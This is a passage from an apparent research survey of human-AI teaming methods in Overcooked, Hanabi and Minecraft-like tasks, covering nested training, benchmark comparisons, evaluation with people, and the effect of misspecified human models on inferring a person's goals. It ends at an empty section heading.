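Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, study this problem in a version of Overcooked with three salads, each of which needs an ingredient from both cooks. An earlier report on the work, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), describes how agents trained by standard methods kept changing recipes when their partners adapted and never settled on one. The researchers' method, nested training, introduces adaptation in stages. Level 0 partners stick to one recipe. Level 1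 partners train with them and learn to identify the recipe. The agent, at level 2, trains with level 1 partners.

Each level stays frozen while the next one trains, so the two sides can't develop a private code. The level 1 partners learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their level 0 partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level 2 agent learned that such partners wait for a lead, and it committed first in 79.6% of episodes.

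The agent succeeded with unfamiliar adaptive partners 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the same network trained with fixed partners. Nested training also raised the success rates of five other network designs, from 35–56% to 68–92%. The choice of training partners therefore mattered more than the design of the network.

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two rounds of five episodes with each of two agents, their nested agent and the partner-identifying agent PACE. The pairs delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Deliveries became more frequent during a round with the nested agent but not with PACE. In simulation, PACE had scored as well as the nested agent when it also had nested training, but the people seem to have played with the original version, which lacked that training.

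This method can fail when the person expects to lead. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Nested training avoids this limit by assuming an order in which the person responds to the agent and the agent anticipates that response. If the person also commits first and waits for the agent to follow, then a and p are both zero, and the person and the agent never match. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model partners who reason at a higher level, and that people may not adapt by this kind of reasoning.

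### Probing and leading

A leader also needs to know what its partner can do. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, compare this to two strangers who speak several languages and have to find the best one they share. Their method trains the agent with some partners who follow one fixed convention and others who can follow several, but none above a certain value. The agent has to discover that limit. In recordings, it heads for the most valuable option and waits to see whether its partner follows. If the partner doesn't, the agent may try the next best option or accept the partner's choice.

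Sriraman and colleagues measure efficiency, the agent's return as a percentage of the highest return possible with its partner. The table shows the results with adaptive partners. In the matching game, both players must repeatedly choose the same action, and in the meeting game they must move to the same landmark.

| Game | Trained only with fixed partners | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, equal rewards | 85.8% | 89.8% |
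| Matching, unequal rewards | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| Meeting, equal rewards | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Meeting, unequal rewards | 78.5% | 88.8% |

Leading helps mainly when some conventions bring higher rewards than others, and it can also make results worse. In the matching game with unequal rewards, two copies of the ConventionPlay agent reached only 60.4% efficiency, while the three comparison agents, each paired with its own copy, reached between 70.6% and 91.7%. One possible reason is that both ConventionPlay copies try to lead. Sriraman and colleagues haven't tested the agent with people.

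Probing costs time, so it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose a pair has settled on a convention that pays 6 per round, and the agent knows another that pays 10. There is an even chance that the partner can follow it, and finding out takes three rounds without reward. With T rounds left, keeping the current convention earns 6T. Probing earns, on average,

(T − 3) × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 8(T − 3),

which is better only if more than 12 rounds remain. Short test games therefore give an agent little reason to probe, even if probing would pay off over weeks of working with the same person.

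Biswas and colleagues found that a wrong first guess usually led to failure in kitchens where each partner could make only some of the recipes. Their agent picked up one ingredient for a recipe and watched its partner's reaction. If the partner couldn't make that recipe, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61% of episodes, but the pair succeeded in only 21% of those. When the agent didn't switch, the pair always failed. Overall, the pair completed the dish in about one in eight episodes that began with a wrong guess.

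A theorem in the same paper states that nested training can't produce private signals. The proof assumes that a single policy can be a best response to every training partner. If the agent loses any reward while it finds out who its partner is, no such policy exists and the proof doesn't apply.

### Steering a team by influence

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, train an agent to move a team towards ways of working that have produced high scores. They first create a pool of simulated teams and reward each member for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. For each teammate, this reward is

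max(P(follow-up | situation, action) − P(follow-up | situation), 0).

Putting an onion within a teammate's reach, for example, earns a reward if it raises the chance that the teammate will soon use it. A transformer then learns to recognise which team in the pool the current play resembles. If it gives team m a probability of p(m), and S(m) is that team's normalised score, the quality of the current play is

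Q = sum over teams m of p(m) × S(m).

While training the final agent, Sheng and Paleja give it a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps, which means the team has started to play more like the successful teams.

Thirty people took part in the test. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other twenty formed ten pairs, each joined by one agent to make a team of three. Every person or pair played in three kitchens with the new agent, a GAMMA agent and an agent trained with MEP partners. The new agent scored significantly higher in four of its twelve comparisons with the other agents, and the remaining eight showed no significant difference. In a kitchen where two cooks must pass ingredients along a chain, it scored 251, against 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. With two people in Forced Coordination, it scored 479, against 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA.

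The game advanced only after everyone had chosen an action, so people had time to work out what the agent was doing. The comparisons cover team scores, so we can't tell from them whether people changed their behaviour because of the agent or the agent played better. Sheng and Paleja also note that the pool of teams may not include the ways people would prefer to cooperate. In the questionnaires, participants reported trusting the machine teammates less than the human ones.

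## Which methods work best when compared on equal terms?

COLE, the method that keeps searching for partners its agent handles badly, scored highest in Counter Circuit when Li and colleagues tested it with 130 students. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it in the same kitchen with 145 people, and it came fourth of five, behind two methods it had beaten in the first study. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods there with 36 students, and COLE came first again.

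This is partly because the groups didn't all test the same version of COLE. The ZSC-Eval version picks difficult partners in a simpler way because the original calculation took too long. Results published under the name COLE can therefore come from quite different agents.

### Why published rankings disagree

The choice of test partners can almost reverse a ranking. The table shows how Wang, Zhang and colleagues' five methods ranked in Counter Circuit with four kinds of partner.

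| Method | People | ZSC-Eval's partners | Human proxy | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MEP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

How methods rank with self-play agents has a correlation of only 0.1 with how they rank with people. Plain self-play comes last in both rankings, and excluding it lowers the correlation to −0.8.

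Wang, Zhang and colleagues made their own test partners by rewarding each one for serving soup and adding a random bonus or penalty for events such as fetching a plate. They chose up to 30 from as many as 194 candidates, picking those whose best responses differed most, because two partners who act differently may still need the same kind of help. To measure the difference, they counted events in the best responses' games, made a table of how similar the counts were, and took its determinant. For two best responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s² if the counts are scaled to the same length, so it is 0 when the two are identical (s = 1).

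These partners ranked the methods exactly as people did in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring they did no better than the human proxy, and both rankings had a correlation of 0.9 with the human one. The comparison covers only five methods in two kitchens, so it is not much evidence. HSP also makes its training partners in nearly the same way as these test partners were made, which may have given it an advantage, although it came first with people too.

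Some kitchen layouts, such as Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, are so easy that even self-play did well, so they reveal little about which method is better. The methods differed more in new layouts where cooks had to pass items in both directions or share a corridor wide enough for one person, and in old layouts with several recipes. Including the easy layouts in an average therefore understates how much the methods differ.

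Whether Other-Play looks close to human teamwork in Hanabi also depends on the human sample used for comparison. In Hu and colleagues' study, players from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) compares this with an average of 17 for pairs of people on the website hanab.live. But the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released from the same website average 23.37, and none scored below 13.

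Whether an AI or a human expert is the better partner can depend on a player's skill. When Hu and colleagues tested their human-regularised Hanabi agents, non-experts generally did better with the agents than with human experts. Experts did clearly better with other experts, though each group played few games.

### Scores when partners differ in skill

A low score may reflect a weak partner instead of a weak agent. The best-response-normalised return corrects for this by dividing the agent's return by the highest return possible with the same partner:

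J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner).

Suppose two agents each play with an expert and a novice:

| | With the expert | With the novice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Agent A | 160 | 10 | 85 |
| Agent B | 130 | 36 | 83 |
| Agent A, normalised | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| Agent B, normalised | 65% | 90% | 77.5% |

Agent A wins on raw score, although it is nearly useless to the novice. Agent B wins clearly after normalisation.

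Ranking the agents by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's, would give the same order as ranking them by raw score. Average regret is 35 for A and 37 for B, and on a fixed set of partners the agent with the higher average return always has the lower average regret. Normalisation changes the ranking because it gives each point lost with the novice five times the weight of a point lost with the expert. That weighting makes sense if everyone should get good help relative to what they can do, but less so if the aim is to serve as many soups as possible.

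Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this measure to show that current methods do worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. They average only the middle half of the normalised scores, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers but can also hide complete failure with one partner in five. *JaxAHT* uses the ordinary average instead.

### The JaxAHT benchmark

The *JaxAHT* benchmark of September 2026 is the most tightly controlled comparison so far. It covers two sizes of a food-collecting game, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring in Overcooked, and Mini Hanabi, which has three colours and three numbers. For each method and task, the researchers proceeded as follows:

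1. Try 140 settings, such as learning rates, or all 90 available settings for Fictitious Co-Play.
2. Choose the setting with the highest normalised return with a separate set of validation partners.
3. Train the method five times with that setting and a fixed budget of 195 million timesteps, or 390 million in Coordination Ring. This includes the cost of creating the training partners.
4. Test the agents with partners that appeared in neither training nor validation.

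Such a search was previously too slow for most university groups. The researchers estimated that 300 training runs of one method would take 202 hours with older software, but they took about two hours with the new software.

Settings made a large difference to every method's score. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but runs the older ones with default settings can therefore make the new method rank higher through tuning alone.

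No method was best in every comparison. ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first in at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi did surprisingly well, given that several of the other methods were designed to fix their weaknesses. The researchers suspect that earlier comparisons controlled computing budgets less strictly. COLE was often the weakest, and did best with partners trained by self-play. It also ranked first with such partners in ZSC-Eval, which suggests that its own population resembles them.

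The benchmark also tested explicit agent modelling, in which part of the network learns to summarise the partner's behaviour and passes the summary to the policy. Two such methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, were compared with a plain agent that had a memory but no separate modelling task. All three did about equally well in the food-collecting game. In Overcooked, MeLIBA was clearly the best, and LIAM also beat the plain agent in Cramped Room. In Mini Hanabi, both modelling methods did much worse than the plain agent.

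The researchers think modelling helped in Overcooked because the cooks take complementary roles, so the right action depends heavily on whether the partner is carrying onions or delivering soup. Elsewhere, an agent with memory may already learn what it needs to know about its partner, and an extra modelling task may interfere with learning to earn reward. They didn't test this explanation directly.

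Some agents scored higher with a test partner than the estimated best response to that partner. The researchers had made these estimates by training an agent with each partner alone for 10 million timesteps, then taking the highest score any of these agents achieved with that partner. A partner who rarely helps to finish a soup may be hard to learn from, while an agent trained with many partners can use skills it learned elsewhere. In the made-up example, an estimate of 30 instead of 40 for the novice would give agent B a normalised score of 120%. Before comparing methods, the researchers raised their estimates to the best scores they had seen, but these may still be too low. Methods that estimate best responses during training, as ROTATE does to calculate regret, can make the same error and overlook partners the agent could serve better.

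The rankings still depend on the chosen test partners. These included hand-written programs, self-play agents and models based on human data. They also included new partners made with CoMeDi, which may have favoured agents trained on CoMeDi's population. The Mini Hanabi partners included no models based on human data, and nobody tested the agents with people.

### How well do stand-ins represent people?

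*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether cross-play scores predict people's opinions of agents. The researchers had 241 people play Hanabi with some of eight agents and rate them as teammates. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the agents' scores when paired with agents from other methods had almost no correlation with the ratings (r = 0.05). The two agents with the highest cross-play scores, versions of Other-Play and a related method called Any-Play, got low ratings.

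Researchers still use simulated partners because they are cheap and repeatable. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, from November 2026, reports scores with other agents and with human proxies in all five original kitchens, as well as a study with people. A human proxy is at least based on human behaviour, but Liang and colleagues found that one cloned from only a few games can favour agents that trained with a similar clone.

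The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, by Dizdarević and colleagues, addresses the shortage of data with proxies, which are models that stand in for human players. The proxies were trained on almost 150,000 human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In two-player games, each proxy's most probable move matched the human's 63% of the time, and its top four moves included the human's 95% of the time. When a hint was possible, people gave one on 47% of turns, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%.

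The proxies stay on the organisers' server, so nobody can train an agent against them. Researchers register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games. The first two-player results were:

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Training with a human clone | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
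| Human-regularised learning | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Human clone | 2.12 | 0 |

Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play have nearly the same mean score, but Other-Play's median is three points higher. An agent that usually plays well can still have a mediocre mean if some of its games score zero. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special Hanabi training, had the highest score in the three-player table, 14.62, but it played only 100 games, and the researchers had no three-player off-belief agent to compare it with.

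All the human games came from players who use one family of conventions, H-group. A beginner who doesn't know them would play differently. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that people have not yet played with the proxies, which would be the real test. For now, the best support is that Siu and colleagues' participants also preferred off-belief agents to a version of Other-Play.

### Tests for awkward situations

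An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a situation that makes the agent fail comes up in one game in 500. A study with 60 games has about an 11% chance of including it, but it will come up about 200 times in 100,000 games of real use.

Knott and colleagues therefore borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where programmers check individual cases that might break a program. They placed Overcooked agents in hand-made situations where the right action was obvious, and ran each 50 times. There were three kinds of test:

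- Unusual kitchens, for example with a finished soup left on a counter or the agent holding something useless. The right response hardly depends on the partner.
- Awkward partners, for example one who insists on delivering a soup while the agent stands in the way.
- Partners the agent can recognise only by remembering what they did, such as one who has stopped playing.

The tests varied details such as starting positions, because these could change a trained agent's behaviour even when they shouldn't matter. No trained agent scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner, set to be as capable as possible, scored 86% on the first kind of test, 95% on the second and 75% on the third, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

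The tests and average reward often led to different conclusions. For example, agents trained with both cloned partners and planners earned more reward than agents trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on the tests. They probably earned more reward because the partners used to measure it were also a mixture of clones and planners.

Passing every test would not prove that an agent is reliable. Knott and colleagues found some of the test cases by watching their agents fail, so other agents may fail in ways that no test covers. They also left out situations with several reasonable actions, where coordination is often hardest.

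### Does the score measure teamwork?

A person can earn a high team score by working around a useless partner. To detect this, Biswas, Palod and colleagues count interdependences, which are cases where one player's action sets up a condition that the other's later action needs. For example, one cook might put an onion on the counter for the other to pick up. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players haven't just passed it back and forth.

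The study tested four agents in Forced Coordination, where neither player can make soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either can. Five of the 36 participants took part in a pilot. The table shows average team scores, constructive hand-overs per game, and how often the agent ignored something the person had put down for it to use.

| Agent | Forced Coordination: score | Hand-overs | Counter Circuit: score | Hand-overs | Ignored |
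|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35.3 | 7.1 | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |

Score and hand-overs correlated strongly in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) and weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). In Forced Coordination, however, the number of hand-overs adds little information beyond the score, because every soup requires four hand-overs (three onions and a plate). At 20 points per soup, the averages there work out to about four hand-overs per soup.

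Counter Circuit is the better test, and a good score there is weak evidence that the players helped each other. Some of the ignored objects may not have been meant for the agents, since people also put things down to free their hands. But the agents did no better with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the counter for them. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play ignored every onion, COLE ignored 89% and MEP ignored 76%.

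Two cooks can work well together with few hand-overs if they divide the kitchen sensibly and keep out of each other's way, but this measure doesn't count that as teamwork. Biswas, Palod and colleagues also added a bonus for constructive hand-overs to the training reward. Hand-overs increased and the score stayed about the same, but they haven't reported how people got on with the resulting agents.

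### When people dislike a partner that scores well

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, found a similar problem in 2021. People played with a learned agent, Other-Play, and a rule-based program without being told which was which. Scores with the two did not differ statistically, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

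The 2025 study with 241 people suggests that the problem lay with that agent and not with learning in general, because off-belief agents got better ratings than the rule-based programs. But the team's score still predicted ratings only weakly (r = 0.20 without the random agent). The variety of an agent's actions predicted ratings somewhat better (r = 0.30), though this measure has only one value per agent, so the result is based on only seven agents, no matter how many people rated them.

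Visible mistakes may matter more than average scores suggest. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know the card was unplayable. Such moves were rare in games between agents, so they would barely affect an average score.

### What a sound study with people would need

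A study should use participants who resemble the intended users and report results separately for beginners and experts. It should also give each method the same tuning budget and train it several times, because a single run may produce an agent that is unusually good or bad for that method.

Human partners are a useful comparison for AI agents. In one of the three studies behind *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two Hanabi games with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learned agent. The paper used data from 409 participants to develop questionnaires about cooperation, which would make ratings easier to compare between studies. Participants shouldn't be able to tell which partners are human, so Hu and colleagues gave everyone random usernames and made their agents wait longer before less certain moves.

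The number of games has to match the size of the difference. As a rough rule, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two agents takes

16 × (standard deviation of scores / d)²

independent games with each agent. If Hanabi scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a one-point difference takes 400 games per agent. Researchers can reduce this by having each person play with both agents, or by using the same decks for both, as Hu and colleagues did with Other-Play. The analysis must then treat games by the same person as related.

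Researchers should also decide which games to exclude before they see the results. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the human-aware agent's lead over self-play was no longer statistically significant when they put the uncooperative games back. Even 400 games would probably miss a failure that occurs once in several thousand, so researchers should also test the agents on hand-made cases.

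## What happens when the agent is wrong about what the person wants?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the agent knew what counted as success because the game gave both players the same score. An assistant in a home or office usually has no score, so it has to work out what a person wants from what they do. If it misjudges how people act, it will also misjudge what their actions reveal about their goals.

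### The assistance game

Researchers describe this problem as an assistance game, a common-payoff game in which only the person knows what earns the reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as follows:

1. The game draws a starting situation and a goal, θ, and shows θ only to the person.
2. At each step, the person chooses an action based on the situation and θ. The agent chooses based on the record of situations and actions so far, which doesn't include θ.
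3. The pair earns a reward that depends on the situation, both actions and θ.

The agent has no aims of its own here. It lacks only information, and the person's actions are its main source. If it uses Bayes' rule, as the type-based methods did, its belief after each action is

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(action | situation, θ).

If the last factor, the human model, is wrong, the agent can observe every action correctly and still become confident in the wrong goal.

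### The Boltzmann model and a habitual detour

Working out a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most methods use one of three human models. The simplest assumes that people always act optimally. Another assumes that they pursue reward while keeping their actions as varied as they can. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better actions more often:

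P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / (sum over actions b of exp(β × Q(s, b; θ))).

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, if θ is their goal. β sets how reliably they pick the better action. When β is zero, they act at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose a person walks to a storeroom every morning. The direct route takes four steps, the route past a garden window takes six, and each step loses 1 point. The agent considers two possible goals. If the person only wants to save time, the direct route is worth −4 and the window route −6. If they also enjoy the window, at 4 points a visit, the direct route is still worth −4 but the window route is worth −2. With β at 1, someone who only wants to save time takes the window route 12% of the time, and someone who also enjoys the window takes it 88%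 of the time.

In fact the person wants to save time, but the corridor was once closed for repairs and they never changed their route back. The agent starts out 95% sure of this goal, but each detour multiplies the odds that the person enjoys the window by e², or about 7.4. The probability it assigns to that explanation rises to 28% after one trip, 74% after two and 96% after three. An agent that opens doors ahead of the person will now open the ones on the long route, which makes the habit even harder to break.

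The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but treats them as independent, so the agent interprets the same mistake three mornings in a row as deliberate. Lowering β to 0.1 makes mistakes more likely under the model, but the agent still comes to favour the window, after 15 detours instead of two. If the model instead assumed that people choose a route once and then repeat it, the belief would stay at 28%, however many trips followed.

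Short-sightedness causes a similar error. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to the nearer of two rewards because the other is out of range. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice makes sense only if the nearer reward is worth at least nearly as much as the other, so the robot infers that it is. In random tasks and a driving task, using the wrong model of the person harmed the robot's inference far more than the person's irrationality did when the robot used the right model.

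### How far wrong can the inferred goal be?

No human model will ever be exact, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's in every situation, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong. This person is very artificial, though, because the person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the recordings.

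Under an extra condition, Hong and colleagues obtain a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier, and c reflects how sharply the recorded actions favour one reward over nearby ones. The bound shrinks in proportion to the model's error. The condition rules out actions that become less likely as some reward grows and then more likely again as it grows further. Many natural biases seem to satisfy it, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

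The researchers also tested the idea with a game in which a pilot lands a spacecraft on a pad and the agent has to infer where the pad is. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. If the agent assumes a near-perfect pilot, a crash short of the pad may look like an attempt to land at the crash site. The researchers trained a model to imitate the recorded play, and as they gradually mixed this clone into the agent's human model, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. However, the clone also stood in for the real pilot, so the final human model was exactly right, which no designer can achieve with a living person.

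Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers that define two rewards. Two rewards can be very close by this measure but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a scale from 0 to 1 on which two rewards are at distance 0 only if they rank all policies alike. They prove that if the agent is even slightly wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future, nothing guarantees that the reward it infers will be less than 0.5 from the person's true reward. At a distance of 0.5, two rewards are almost unrelated. The same lack of guarantee holds for any error about how actions change the world.

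An agent with a slightly wrong discount can mistake indifference for a strong preference. Suppose a person gains 990 points on entering a room and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. If each step of delay reduces the value of points by 1%, the later loss is worth 990 now, so the two cancel and the visit has no effect on behaviour. If the reduction is 2%, the loss is worth 980 and every visit is worth 10 points. Larger gains and losses would make the error larger, and the person's behaviour doesn't limit their size.

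The two papers are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes cases like this one. Their bound for discount errors is also very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discounts of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a divergence of up to 500, which is of almost no use to a designer. Skalse and Abate describe what could happen when any reward is possible. They acknowledge that a shorter list of possible rewards might avoid the problem if it includes the true one.

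In Skalse and Abate's analysis, which assumes unlimited data, an error in β is harmless because it doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. Learning the whole human model from the same recordings is harder. They cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a single set of data can't reveal both the reward and the human model, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. For instance, the storeroom trips could be those of a person who enjoys the window or of a hurried person with a habit.

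### People who are still finding out what they want

All of this assumes the person knows their own goal. Someone rearranging a desk may be trying out positions to see which they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with a bandit, a task in which a player repeatedly chooses among "arms" that pay out at unknown rates. The person asks for an arm, and the robot decides which one to pull. The person then sees the payout, but the robot sees only the person's requests.

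The researchers simulated five kinds of learner, each playing 50 rounds with four arms, and trained a robot to help each kind. They trained another robot on the assumption that the person already knows the best arm but sometimes chooses a different one by mistake. They then paired every robot with every learner. The table shows how much total reward changed compared with having no robot.

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot expects another kind of learner | Robot assumes the person already knows |
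|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly takes the best arm so far | +2.13 | −2.20 to −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −2.21 to +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Takes each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −1.53 to +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | −1.19 to +2.51 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.09 to −0.28 | −1.50 |

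For four of the five learners, help from a robot that ignored their learning was worse than no help. The near-optimal learner did worse with help than without it even when the robot was trained for that learner, because there was little to improve and the robot's training was only approximate.

Chan and colleagues prove that a robot and a person who is still learning what they like can get stuck on the worse of two options. The person might try an unfamiliar option once, get no reward, and go back to a familiar one. A robot that assumes they already know what they want will choose the familiar option every time they ask for it, so neither discovers that the other one is better. In a version where the robot could act first, robots that modelled the person's learning tried the options for them, then watched which one the person chose and settled on it.

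Some learners who did worse alone were easier to help than the best learners. Staying after a win and switching after a loss is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, but the robot can infer from every choice whether the last pull paid out. With the right robot, a learner using this strategy did almost as well as the best unassisted one.

A robot trained for people who mostly choose the option that has worked best so far also helped the three other learners who had room to improve. An assistant may therefore not need a perfect model of how someone learns. But all the learners were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues call for research into the strategies people really use.

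### The cook who wants tomatoes

A person can also know exactly what they want and care about something other than the score. The tomato cooks did, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoiled their plans. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* traces this kind of failure to the agent's training partners. They all pursued the game's score, and the tomatoes were further away than the onions, so none of them cooked tomatoes.

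Hidden-utility Self-Play, or HSP, instead creates partners who want different things:

1. Give each partner a hidden reward by drawing random weights for events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup.
2. Train the partner to maximise its hidden reward, alongside a teammate that maximises the game's score.
3. Keep the partners whose games differ most in how often these events occur.
4. Train the final agent with these partners and an equal number of MEP partners, who pursue the game's score.

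With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent scored 277.9, while three agents trained with other populations scored between 15.6 and 23.3.

The researchers then recruited 60 people and assigned them to five kitchens. In a warm-up, people played however they liked and ranked the agents by helpfulness. They clearly preferred HSP. Afterwards they tried to score as high as possible. In the tomato kitchen, the HSP agent put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled pot 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. It also correctly added tomatoes to a tomato soup 1.41 times per game, which none of the others did. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others, so preparing for tomato cooks had hurt its score little. These samples are small, with roughly a dozen people in each kitchen.

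The paper proves that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it the best choice. A habit and a preference can therefore produce the same training partner. This does no harm in HSP because the final agent learns to fit in with the partner's behaviour to raise the game's score, and never tries to satisfy the hidden reward. Helping with tomato soup is worthwhile because it earns points. If a person wanted tidy counters, which earn nothing, the agent would have no reason to help. Designers also choose which events the hidden rewards can depend on, so if a person's wish involves none of those events, there may be no training partner that matches it.

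### Building an unknown house

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in which the agent has to serve the person's goal. In a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft, the person sees a transparent outline of a house and the agent doesn't. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing it incorrectly loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the agent can't keep a list of them.

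A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so building usually lost points. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It then uses these predictions to search ahead for useful actions. With a simulated builder, the agent built 27% of an average house and reduced the builder's own placing and breaking from 200 actions to 158.

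Any such agent needs a human model to train with, and the researchers compared eight. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning. One approximated the Boltzmann model, and the other used AlphaZero, a method originally developed for board games. Three were clones of human players, trained on different parts of 18 recorded games by five people. The last three combined a clone with a search for reward, a form of human-regularised planning. The table shows both reinforcement learning models, plus the clone and the combined model that used all the recordings. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted what people did when they built alone.

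| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent with each of the eight models and tested each agent with all eight. Agents trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with clones that search did best. An agent trained with a flawless builder has probably never learned that a misplaced block may be a mistake rather than part of the design. The comparison favours the human-like models, because six of the eight test partners were based on the same few recordings. The plain clone predicted people slightly better than the clone with search but built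 much more slowly.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, which were AssistanceZero trained on the clone with search, an agent trained to imitate a human assistant, and an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation agent and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. No participant played with an agent trained on a rational human model, so the evidence against those models comes from simulation.

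### When a crude human model is enough

Some assistants can manage with a much simpler model of the person. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) considers an app that encourages someone to do physical therapy. The app models the person's recovery as a single line of steps towards a healthy shoulder. Each time, it can make the exercise feel less of a burden, help the person give more weight to the future, or do nothing.

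Nofshin and colleagues treat two human models as equivalent if they lead to the same help in every situation, even if they predict different behaviour. They identify a class of more complicated people for whom a simple model still leads to the best help. The simple model also led to helpful choices for many simulated people outside that class. It is also practical for an app that may get only tens or hundreds of interactions before the person gives up.

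The person has told the app that their goal is to recover, so the app treats a skipped session as a sign that the exercise is unpleasant or that recovery feels far away. If the person has stopped wanting the therapy, every version of the app's model leads to the wrong help.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

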